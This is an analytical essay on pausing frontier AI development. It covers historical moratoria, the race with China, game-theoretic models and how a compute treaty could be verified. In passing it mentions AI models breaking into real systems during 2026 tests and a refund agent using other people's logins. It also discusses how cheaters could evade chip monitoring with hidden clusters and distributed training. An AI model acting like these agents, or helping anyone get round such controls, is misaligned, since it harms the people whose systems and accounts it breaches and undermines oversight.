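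A funder can enforce a halt without a law because scientists who ignore it lose their funding. That power covers only research the funder pays for. The 2026 policy is meant to extend it by requiring universities that take federal money to report risky work that others fund.

The condition for lifting a halt seems to affect how the halt ends more than whether people obey it. In 1974, the scientists set a condition they could meet themselves, and they met it in months. The virus pause depended on officials who missed their own deadline by more than two years. Amazon and Microsoft were waiting for Congress, so halts they had described as temporary have lasted six years. The condition for heritable editing, broad agreement in society, has no test. An AI pause that waits for "scientific consensus" could likewise have no clear end, which would suit people who want a ban but not those who agreed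 to a pause.

### The halts people remember

These four cases are not a random sample, because halts that held are more likely to be remembered than appeals that nobody followed. Asilomar, for example, is famous partly because it worked and because eminent scientists ran it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists and officials have proposed 100 halts and 10 of them held. If historians remember eight of the successes and eight of the 90 failures, halts will seem to work half the time, when the real rate is one in ten.

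People can also underestimate how often restraint has succeeded, because when people quietly decide not to build a technology, there is no accident or court case to remember.

The more serious problem is that people tend to halt work when they have little to lose by halting it. The 1974 moratorium may have worked because it involved few actors and had a narrow scope, or because nobody was yet making money from recombinant DNA. Four cases are too few to show which explanation is right, but a failed attempt helps. The 2023 open letter on AI concerned only a handful of labs and their largest training runs, yet none of the labs stopped. Having few actors is evidently not enough when each has a lot to lose. An older failure supports this conclusion. In 1899, governments meeting at The Hague agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. When the ban came up for renewal in 1907, several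 major powers declined, and aircraft bombed cities in the First World War.

### How far the comparison reaches frontier AI

The most obvious difference between these halts and an AI pause is the commercial stakes. The virus pause affected 21 projects, and Amazon gave up one use of one product. Frontier models are the main product of OpenAI and Anthropic, so a long halt would threaten the companies themselves.

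Katja Grace, who leads the research group AI Impacts, thinks people give incentives too much weight. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) and a later AI Impacts project on "resisted technological temptations", she collected technologies that societies held back despite large potential gains, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering and human cloning. She writes that the FDA blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A, a common bacterium, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also argues that people have no real incentive to build a technology that is likely to kill them, however profitable it seems.

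Her cases refute the claim that people always build whatever is valuable. They give less support to a worldwide AI pause, because much of the restraint was local. Germany closed its last nuclear plants in 2023, while China kept building new ones. That is a success for Germans who feared a nearby accident, but a dangerous AI model could do harm far from the country that allowed it. The vaccine case also shows that a halt can hold for decades and still be a mistake. Her point about incentives is sound only for developers who believe the danger is high, and AI company leaders disagree about whether it is.

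These cases are weaker evidence about technologies that militaries want. Governments didn't need heritable editing to defend themselves, but they want AI for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons. Armed forces do sometimes give up a technology. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, before any treaty required it. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning such weapons and then expanded its program in secret, which is why arms-control agreements usually depend on some form of inspection.

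Easy copying also makes AI harder to halt, since nobody can recall an open-weight model. But training a new frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, whereas a biologist who wanted to break the 1974 moratorium needed little more than enzymes, bacteria and an ordinary laboratory. In that respect, frontier training should be easier to stop than the biology was, at least until better methods let developers reach the same capability with far fewer chips.

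## Does a pause help if others keep building?

According to the replacement objection, if a rival will soon build an equivalent system, one developer's restraint changes who causes the harm and when, but does not prevent it. Anthropic uses a version of this argument to explain why it builds frontier models. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, a legal and security publication, the company argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier.

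The objection that others will keep building works only if a rival can build the system, the result would be about as dangerous, it would arrive soon, and the rival would work at the same speed whatever the first developer did. People often assume the last condition, although labs copy one another's methods and react to one another's releases.

### Harms a rival would repeat

Cancelling a system does prevent the harms that depend on that system. The Hugging Face breach, for example, depended on one company's faulty test environment. If a vendor cancels its refund agent, that agent can't find a manager's login in a shop's old tickets.

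Other harms can happen as long as any sufficiently capable system is available. A criminal who wants help breaking into a bank's network will use whichever capable model he can get. If five companies would have offered one and one of them pauses, he can still choose from the other four. Job losses are similar, because a rival's agent can replace the same clerks.

One lab's pause reduces the overall risk of losing control of a model only to the extent that labs' failures are independent. Suppose, for illustration, that two labs each run a 10% risk of losing control. If their failures are independent, the combined risk is 19%, and it falls to 10% when one lab stops. If the same flaw would cause both labs to fail, the risk is 10% whether or not one stops. Carlsmith suggests that the failures may not be fully correlated. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all had models break into real systems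 during tests in 2026, which suggests some shared causes.

A delay can also help when others are certain to build an equivalent model. Anthropic claimed in April 2026 that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown security holes in major operating systems and browsers. According to Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), Anthropic gave about 40 organizations, and later about 150, access to the model instead of releasing it to the public. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts an equally capable Chinese model only months away. Attackers will eventually get such a model even if Mythos is held back, but they won't be able to use any hole that defenders have already repaired everywhere.

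### How long the leads are

According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei thinks the leading US labs are usually within a few months of one another, and that their lead over Chinese models is seldom more than six to 12 months. The order among the US labs can change quickly. In May, Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as leading, while three other companies spent billions with less success. By November 18, Google had released four Gemini 4 models and claimed first place on an index of coding agents.

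Most estimates put Chinese AI models a little over half a year behind US models. The research institute Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, and 80,000 Hours gives six and a half months. Epoch measures the gap between public releases, but US labs often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs seem to release theirs sooner. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the US lead.

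These figures also give a rough idea of the gap between closed and open-weight models, because most leading Chinese companies publish their best models' weights. Within a year of a closed US model's release, anyone may be able to download a model about as capable.

The US lead would probably be longer if Chinese labs couldn't draw on US labs' work. US labs have about 16 times as much computing power, and the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that this should put them 13 months ahead. It thinks Chinese labs make up about half of that gap through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. ChinaTalk describes one such campaign by Alibaba that involved 151 million exchanges. Chinese labs can also wait a few months and buy the same training data for much less, or adopt methods that US labs have already shown to work.

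This dependence weakens the replacement objection, because a leader that slows down also slows its followers. If US labs held each new model back for an extra six months before release, Chinese labs would have to wait longer for something to copy, and the gap might hardly change. That delay wouldn't slow research inside the US labs, but limiting their compute would. ChinaTalk expects such limits to shrink the US lead without eliminating it. The think tank's figures suggest that US labs would lose a little over three months of their lead if they gave up half their compute, assuming that a 16-fold advantage, which is four doublings, is worth 13 months.

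The evidence on distillation is thin, as ChinaTalk admits, and all these estimates describe the past. Thanh Niên's *Anthropic cho rằng Mỹ có thể dẫn trước Trung Quốc 2 năm*, a Vietnamese news report, says Anthropic has argued that the US lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the United States and its allies act quickly to restrict China's access to chips and to distillation. The same report cites Zhang Chi, a former ByteDance engineer now at Peking University, who thinks Chinese AI is already falling further behind because it lacks advanced chips and good data. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports instead that China is steadily narrowing the gap.

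### What a lead can buy

A lab that is three months ahead can spend at most three months on safety before a rival catches up. It should plan on less, since it can't see the models its rivals haven't released. Anthropic's six-week delay would use up half of such a lead.

If safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, three months of it at a lab's usual level of effort would remove about 23% of the later danger, seven months about 45%, and 13 months about 67%. Longer leads also allow more kinds of work. Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, would use a slowdown to investigate individual incidents, improve interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and build a well-funded industry of outside auditors. Three months is long enough for a lab to investigate an incident but too short to create an auditing industry.

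A US lab that pauses alone can pause only for as long as its lead over the next US lab before it falls behind. If the US labs slow down together, they can use their seven to nine month lead over China, so a coordinated pause within one country could be several times as long as a unilateral one. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about achieving this through domestic regulation, because governments already exist to solve coordination problems that companies can't. No equivalent authority exists between countries.

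In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei treats the lead over China as the limit on how far democracies can slow down, the same limit that Gan's deadline represents. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible". In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Zilan Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, reports that she asked people in Washington how large that was and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that fear of China makes any lead feel too small, because people count Chinese advantages that have little effect on frontier models. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but that doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced chips.

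Qian also points out that the US could widen its lead by advancing its own AI, including through recursive self-improvement. That would speed up the process Amodei wants to slow. Export controls avoid this problem, but NDTV notes that China could respond by restricting the rare earths that American weapons makers need.

### The race as a game

Axios describes the labs as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. Carlsmith thinks this may be too pessimistic. He imagines two countries that could each rush to build superintelligence. If your country builds it first, the risk of human extinction is 50%, and otherwise you get a world order on your terms. If the rival builds it first, the risk is 60%, and otherwise the order is on the rival's terms. If neither rushes, the eventual risk is 10%,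 and otherwise the two countries share an order somewhere between those two.

Let extinction be worth 0, your own order 1 and the shared order w. If the rival holds back, rushing is worth 0.5 to you and holding back is worth 0.9w. Holding back is therefore better when

0.9w > 0.5, which means w > 0.56 (approximately)

If the rival rushes, staying out leaves you with a 40% chance of living under the rival's order. Joining the race gives you some chance of finishing first, which is safer and better for you, so rushing too is your best response. The table shows your payoffs if the shared order is worth 0.8, the rival's order is worth 0.2, and each side is equally likely to win a race.

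| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| You rush | 0.50 | 0.29 |

If the rival's payoffs have the same pattern, this is a stag hunt, a game named after a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can catch a stag only together. If both countries hold back, neither gains by rushing, because its payoff would fall from 0.72 to 0.50. If both rush, neither gains by stopping alone. Both outcomes are stable, but both countries prefer the one where they hold back.

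If the value of the shared order falls to 0.5, holding back together is worth 0.45, which is less than the 0.50 from rushing alone but more than the 0.29 from a race. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, although the risks of extinction are unchanged. The kind of game therefore depends partly on how bad each side thinks the other's victory would be. If the shared order is worth the average of the two countries' orders, it passes the 0.56 threshold only when the rival's order is worth more than about 0.11, so a government that considers the rival's victory hardly better than extinction will want to rush even if the rival holds back.

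Even in a stag hunt, it makes sense to cooperate only if you expect the other side to. With the payoffs in the table, holding back is the better choice if you think the rival is at least 49% likely to do the same. If the shared order is worth 0.6 instead of 0.8, that threshold rises to 84%, which is why being able to verify a pause matters so much. Carlsmith warns that pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will defect has a reason to defect first. More players make it harder to be confident that everyone will hold back. If four rivals are each 90% likely to hold back, and decide independently, the chance that all four do is 66%.

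### When the players disagree about the risk

Carlsmith stresses that false beliefs can make the situation worse than either game. Suppose one country thinks the risk of extinction is 5% if anyone rushes and 1% if nobody does. It will rush unless the shared order is worth at least 0.96, almost as much as its own. It may not even want an agreement, because it thinks an agreement would remove little danger. Promises from its rival won't change that, though better evidence about the danger might.

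Overconfidence has a similar effect. In Carlsmith's example, your country is the safer builder, but two countries can't both be right if each believes it is the safer one. If the rival accepted that its own system carried the 60% risk, it would hold back whenever it valued the shared order above 0.44, provided you held back too. Because each developer tends to trust its own safety work, both may race when at least one of them should not.

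Skepticism about superintelligence can also slow a race. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* claims that China's leaders don't really believe in superintelligence and plan to stay a year or two behind while they put AI into factories and weapons. If so, they have little reason to make concessions to secure a halt, but also less reason to rush toward the most dangerous systems. The post is an American blogger's interpretation from November 2025, and Chinese policy may have changed since.

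In some versions of the game, stopping alone is the best choice. Suppose the rival's order is worth 0.5 to you and a two-way race raises the risk of extinction from 60% to 75%, because each side's mistakes add to the danger. Staying out is then worth 0.20 and racing 0.19. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thinks the labs had reached a point like this by August 2026. In a passage quoted in thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, he argued that capabilities research at a frontier lab was no longer rational for anyone, and that if one lab stopped, it would be easier for others to follow. thezvi didn't agree yet, but wrote that he was much less confident than he had been two weeks earlier.

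### Positions on pacing and stopping

In his November essay, Amodei rejects a stop because he believes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He wants to pace development instead, in three steps. First, a company can admit embedded evaluators on its own. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from their governments. Third, those governments would seek an agreement with countries such as China.

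Amodei thinks one company's restraint can influence others. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then nearly always become more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". This is his own account, and rivals may copy an easy practice more readily than a months-long delay. He concedes that a company at the front has the most influence but also accelerates the field. thezvi thinks the influence doesn't justify the acceleration, because Anthropic's example encourages other labs to race toward superintelligence as well as toward better safety, and even the best current safety practices are, in his view, badly inadequate.

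*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by employees that now has 1,386 signatories, accepts much of the replacement objection. It says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Amodei signed it, as did research leaders at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

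The signatories disagree about what should follow. According to The Decoder, Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, would like the labs to design the arrangements voluntarily before the government steps in. The policy writer Dean Ball envisions a temporary slowdown to a pace still much faster than today's. Thomas puts the chance of an outcome about as bad as human extinction at around 40%, though he calls his numbers very approximate.

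Advocates of a full halt want more than the ability to slow down later. The Future of Life Institute's statement against superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories when the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. In August 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta demanding a pause, and quoted their earlier promises to stop if they couldn't control their models. He did not address the letter to Google or xAI, so two large American developers would still have been at work even if all three companies had complied. Sanders added that senators would act if the companies did not, and a law could cover all five companies.

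Other advocates accept that a halt has to include China. Carlsmith cites a 2025 proposal by Scher and colleagues for a treaty to stop further AI progress, with the United States and China as members. He doubts that such a halt could last for decades, because many actors could build dangerous AI, new leaders might withdraw their countries, and inspectors would struggle to detect research on algorithms. He prefers restraint that applies at each new level of capability and includes a way to approve the next step.

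Nora Belrose, who fears that enforcing a global pause could lead to tyranny, also expects a partial pause to backfire. She predicted in 2023 that the least safety-conscious researchers would move to countries outside the agreement, and that illegal labs would rent computing power there. If so, the labs that replaced the paused ones would be more dangerous. Her prediction is plausible for small projects, but a frontier lab that moved abroad would need an enormous number of advanced chips, and US companies control most of the supply that AI labs now use.

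President Trump opposes any slowdown and has said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*). David Sacks, his former AI adviser, estimated the US lead at six to nine months, so "every month counts". Both assume that China would maintain its speed if the United States slowed down, but the evidence on distillation suggests that China would also slow down somewhat.

An analysis from China's Fudan University examines Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report on AI that could build its own successors. According to the analysis, Anthropic argued that a pause by one lab would achieve much less than a joint one, and that a meaningful pause would require well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification. The analysis calls such a pause unrealistic. It argues that outsiders can't easily detect training in private data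 centers, that models would change several times while governments negotiated, and that no agreement could cover thousands of startups, university labs and open-source groups. The last argument is weaker for frontier training, which only a few companies can afford.

The analysis also casts doubt on Anthropic's motives. Three days before it published the report, the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Five days after publication, it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A pause would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and so prolong Anthropic's advantage. These facts help explain why a competitor might not trust Anthropic's warning, though they don't show that it was false. The analysis comes from one university and is not a statement of Chinese government policy. Beijing agreed to a dialogue with Washington on AI in September.

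A Chinese lab has a further reason to refuse a pause at current levels, which would keep it in second place. Amodei's plan would ask China to cooperate on safety while the United States kept its export controls and tried to maximize its lead. In Carlsmith's game, that makes the shared order less valuable to China, perhaps so much that holding back is no longer worthwhile.

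## Can a pause be verified and enforced?

A government that pauses AI development because it expects its rival to do the same needs a way to check that the rival has paused. The United States and China would each want proof that no lab in the other country was still training models. Most proposals for verifying this focus on AI chips, because inspectors can count them.

### Why most proposals act on chips

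Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). In an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, the Berkeley statistician William Fithian estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months, in a data center larger than Central Park.

Very few companies can make these chips. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, by Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, says that each machine travels on 20 trucks and three cargo planes, and that its mirrors come from a single German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, adds that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and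 that only three firms make the fast memory they need. It concludes that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt all new production if they had to, because there are so few plants to close.

Some of these bottlenecks are better places to intervene than others. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a paper on AI video, cites an estimate that the four largest designers of AI chips used about 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic production. (Packaging is the step that joins a processor to its memory.) Limits on packaging or memory would therefore fall mostly on AI, while limits on logic production would also affect makers of other electronics.

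Once a model exists, a few chips are enough to run it. Barnett notes that the weights of the top open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training also leaves copies of the weights on many chips, and nobody has found a way to prove to another country that every copy is gone. Governments can stop a training run by watching a limited number of large data centers, but to stop people from using a finished model, they have to watch every machine that could run it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that if dangerous systems already exist, authorities would have to concentrate on inference (running a model), and limits on training would matter less.

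### A treaty with compute thresholds

The most detailed treaty proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California group that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt the advance of AI, possibly for decades, while letting people keep using existing models.

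The agreement would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low by current standards. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Astra's training took about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the limit, if each of its chips did only as much work as an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model.

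To enforce the limits, the coalition would find existing chips and track new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would search for chips using sales records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Nobody could keep chips with more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to those facilities, and tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the inspectors' work.

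Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, they perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. The owner of an unmonitored cluster of this size could therefore break the lower limit of 10^22 FLOP in about a week, but would need about two years, or more clusters, to break the upper limit of 10^24.

The agreement also restricts research on better algorithms and on ways to defeat the inspections. Members would punish violations with sanctions, visa bans and export controls, and would disrupt a superintelligence project "if needed". Scher and colleagues guess that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would catch up with them in a couple of years. They admit that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and offer it as an end point that governments could reach in stages.

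### Pause buttons and hardwired pauses

Some designs would build the limits into the chips. *Building the Pause Button* introduces one such project by a team at PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt.

A "pause button" proposed in June 2025 would stop any training run above a dangerous amount of compute. One layer would change the hardware, for example by making chips count their operations and stop at a set limit, or by giving them only slow connections to other chips. Slow connections would hinder the training of large models, which requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, but would still let a few chips answer a customer's question. Another layer would track chips, their components and their users through the supply chain. Governments would also impose export controls, production caps and licenses.

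A shutdown mechanism has to be built into chips before it is needed, and most existing chips don't have one. It also has to withstand attacks by a government that owns the chips and can take them apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), which grew out of a 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, considers how chips could report how much compute a job used without revealing the job itself. It lists possible attacks and open research questions for each mechanism. Barnett wrote in 2026 that monitoring devices still had to progress beyond prototypes.

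In October 2026, a team of 26 researchers proposed a "hardwired pause" that would replace the chips instead. Factories would switch from making chips that can train models to making inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are useless for training new ones. Training requires a chip to work out how each weight contributed to an error and then adjust that weight, whereas running a model only requires using the weights as they are. According to Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author of the proposal, an inference-only chip restricts the operations that training needs.

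A chip could also have one approved model built permanently into its circuits. Such chips already exist, but developers replace their models so often that the chips soon go out of date. Eichengreen and colleagues expect the chips to become more attractive during a pause, because the models would stop changing. They don't mention the safety drawback that nobody could retrain the model to fix a fault. If the refund agent ran on such a chip and turned out to use other people's logins, the vendor would have to add an outside filter or buy new chips.

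Old chips would remain a problem for years. Governments would have to register them, check that nobody used them for training, and retire them as new ones arrived. In an English version of the same article, published by Mint, Eichengreen and colleagues suggest keeping some old chips in "scientific preserves" under international control, where researchers could train models in the open. Safety researchers would probably need these preserves, since a pause achieves much more if they learn something during it.

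According to the report, the pause could last "a decade or more", depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. The report assumes that both the United States and China want to pause and will do so if each can verify that the other has stopped. The plan's feasibility therefore depends on a political change that has not happened, and Holliday says political willingness may be the hardest part.

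### How governments could lose the option

Barnett, who also works at MIRI, asks what could prevent governments from restraining AI later, even if they decided they had to. He identifies 15 pathways, sorts them into four groups, and rates each by how hard it would be to reverse.

| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | None | Governments lose track of existing chips, or of new production | Cheats learn to fool the chip monitors |
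| Training thresholds | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer running times make small models powerful | Developers train across scattered clusters; research limits fail | None |
| Dangerous models | Someone develops one, releases one, or releases one that can survive without human help | None | None |
| Politics | None | Society comes to depend on AI; AI spreads to more countries or alliances shift | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; threats of enforcement lack credibility |

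The five changes in the second column involve knowledge or software that people can copy. Governments could in principle buy back or confiscate chips, and a new leader could accept inspections that the last one refused, but nobody can erase a better training method once people know it. Barnett also counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help someone build a catastrophic one, so a model that automates AI research would close off the option even if it never hurt anybody directly.

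The pathways make one another worse. For example, better methods for training across scattered clusters become more dangerous if thousands of chips disappear into an unmonitored market. Barnett therefore recommends early measures that would not stop AI development now. Governments could require new chips to prove their location before they work, steer small buyers toward renting chips through large data centers instead of buying them directly, and keep the supply chain concentrated.

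His ratings are judgments, and the political ones are the most debatable. He calls the growth of AI companies' influence reversible, but it could become hard to undo once those companies run much of the economy. Opinion can also move toward restraint. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith writes that political will could change dramatically as AI begins to transform the world.

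### What happens to a fixed threshold

Better algorithms are a particular problem for any rule based on training compute. Barnett cites estimates that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the factor is g, the time in years for a thousandfold cut is

t = ln(1,000) / ln(g)

This gives 6.3 years when g is 3 and 1.7 years when g is 60. The table applies both rates to a model that takes 10^27 FLOP today, roughly the estimate for Astra.

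| Compute needed for the same capability | Years at 3 times a year | Years at 60 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 2.1 | 0.6 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, developers could legally train a model as capable as Astra after 6.3 years at the slow rate, or after less than two years at the fast rate. They would need about 100 chips instead of 100,000. At that point, someone with 16 unmonitored H100s could train a model that matches DeepSeek-R1 in about three days, and one that matches Astra in two years.

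Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but they would have to cut it by two-thirds every year at the slow rate of progress and by 98% at the fast one. Each cut would bring more clusters and people under the rules. For the thousandfold margin to last ten years under a fixed limit, progress would have to stay below a factor of two a year, which is slower than even the lowest estimate. The hardwired pause has the same problem, because old training chips that evade the census become more useful as methods improve. A ten-year pause is plausible only if governments also slow the research or find nearly all the chips.

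These rates come from a period when labs were spending heavily to improve their methods. Progress would probably slow during a pause, since researchers could no longer test ideas in large training runs. The range is also too wide to be a good basis for choosing a schedule.

A training limit also does not cover gains from extra computation while a model is in use. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that models trained below 10^25 FLOP can reach frontier-level performance by reasoning for longer, trying a problem many times, or using tools in a well-designed agent. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) had warned that regulators were writing rules around pretraining just as companies turned to reasoning models. Its suggestion that pretraining might be nearing its limits looks less convincing after Astra, but the rules do have this gap. Under a hardwired pause, existing models could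 become more capable as people bought more inference-only chips and learned to use them better. Barnett replies that if dangerous performance takes a lot of compute, it may be possible only on large clusters that inspectors already watch.

### Hidden clusters and scattered training

Advocates of a chip moratorium disagree about how hard data centers are to hide. *We need a hardware moratorium now* claims that data centers are easy to hide and chip factories are not, so governments should target chip production. Fithian thinks a frontier-scale data center would also be very hard to hide, partly because companies report expensive equipment to the tax authorities to reduce their taxes. He adds that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

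Tax records are a good way to find honest owners, but they are less help with government-owned chips or smuggled ones, which Barnett expects to lack the usual paperwork. In *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, Krueger (2026) reports that he and his co-authors on the hardwired-pause study think governments could locate and control more than 99.9% of existing chips. The remainder could still matter. If the world had 20 million AI chips, a number chosen for illustration, 0.1% would be 20,000, which is enough for a frontier training run at the lower end of Barnett's range. A cheat would have to bring most of those chips together, but the number needed would fall every year.

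The figure also comes from an advocate of an immediate, indefinite international moratorium. Krueger founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute*, he had already called for dismantling the AI chip supply chain.

A developer could instead train one model across many small clusters linked over the internet. Using the earlier figures, eight clusters of 16 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about three months and would cost around $4 million, which even a small company could afford. Finishing a run the size of Astra's in six months would take about 4,000 such clusters (64,000 chips) and $2 billion, even if slow connections wasted none of that capacity. Distributed training is therefore currently much more useful for evading the MIRI proposal's low limit than for secretly overtaking the frontier, though better algorithms would gradually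 change that.

Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters, since large models need a lot of it, or making the permitted clusters smaller. Internet providers could look for the traffic patterns of a distributed training run, although a skilled cheat might disguise them. Frontier companies are publishing research that makes distributed training more efficient.

*How to Catch a GPU* is fairly optimistic about tracking small clusters. It accepts that smaller numbers of chips are easier to acquire outside an agreement, but finds no cluster size at which chip tracking fundamentally breaks down. This suggests that confidence in tracking would decline gradually over time.

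### Military sites

Armed forces may keep AI chips at sites that foreign inspectors aren't allowed to enter. Even if a government has no secret training program, it can't prove this to a rival without allowing some form of inspection. Barnett suggests checking sensitive sites indirectly, through satellite images, power supplies and chip purchases. As a last resort, a country could switch off or disconnect its chips and let inspectors confirm it, but it would then lose the use of them.

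Negotiators could also let each side keep a small, declared stock of military chips. But a stock too small for frontier training today might be large enough in three years.

Cold War arms control gives some reason to think that rival states could verify a pause. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) notes that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to let each other's inspectors onto missile sites, and Barnett cites the later START treaties, which also allowed intrusive checks between governments that deeply distrusted each other. The 1987 treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of building a banned missile. Inspectors had an easier task with missiles because they could count them and watch a crew destroy them, which is possible with chips but not with a trained model.

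Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* credits American military protection, more than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, with persuading allies not to build nuclear weapons. There were five recognized nuclear powers when countries ratified the treaty, and four more countries have since acquired the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and only North Korea signed and later withdrew, so the record is weaker evidence against treaties than the total suggests. But it supports the argument that an AI agreement has to cover countries that don't want to join, and that its members would need some way to put pressure on them.

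### Limits on research

Governments may have to restrict research as well as chips, because better methods let developers build more capable AI while staying under any given compute threshold. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would require some limits on research. Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances toward superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify, and would check compliance through interviews with researchers and whistleblower programs. They believe relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so other countries might notice if a government recruited many of them into a secret project.

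The treaty's limits on research are probably its weakest part. Work on an algorithm that makes training cheaper may look like ordinary efficiency research, and the same idea could help both a hospital and a superintelligence project. During the pause on virus research, scientists and officials couldn't always agree on which experiments it covered, even though a grant application described each one. AI researchers can work from almost anywhere with a laptop and rented chips. Some might move abroad, as Belrose predicted, and a government could hide its own program by classifying it.

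AI itself could also do the research. Interviews are useless if the researcher is a model, and Barnett warns that such models could improve algorithms quickly through inference alone. Holliday points out that a model running on inference-only chips couldn't train its successor on them. It might still design a better training method, which a cheater could use on a smaller number of hidden chips. Both designs therefore work best if governments adopt them before AI can do most AI research.

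### Whether inspectors could catch a violation in time

Eichengreen and colleagues describe a pause as a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of cooperation afterward. They expect the threat of that loss to discourage cheating. The threat works in trade disputes, where there is always another round. It works less well if a country believes that a secret breakthrough would give it a permanent advantage, since nobody could punish it later. Inspections therefore have to find the violation early enough for the other side to respond.

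*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyzes this problem with a formal model. One case it considers is Plan A, a proposal in which the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause AI development in 2035 at the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each side would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit the data centers. But if total compute keeps growing while both sides comply, a country that breaks the agreement can advance faster in the fourth year than in the first.

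Suppose that at the start of a pause, a secret push to a decisive lead would take 24 months, and the other side would need nine months to discover it and respond. The agreement is safe because the response would come in time. If compute then quadruples and progress speeds up in proportion, the same push takes six months and the response comes too late. The agreement can therefore become unstable without anyone changing their behavior. The extra compute is the same overhang that could speed up progress after a pause ends. The hardwired pause has an advantage here because it stops production of training-capable chips, though existing chips would remain for some time.

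The capability level at which countries pause also affects how long inspectors have to respond to a violation. *AI breakout time* argues that each new model speeds up work on the next, so a violator who starts close to a dangerous capability needs less time to reach it. A threshold set well below that capability gives inspectors more time but means giving up more of AI's benefits.

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log every use of their chips, recording the time spent, the model and the type of work, so that auditors can catch cheating. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 66% of its compute to 20%. They admit that a company under pressure could get around the basic version, and estimate that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. That may be accurate enough for a slowdown. But if the error is a share of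 the company's total compute, a company with a million chips could hide the work of 60,000, which is too much for a complete halt.

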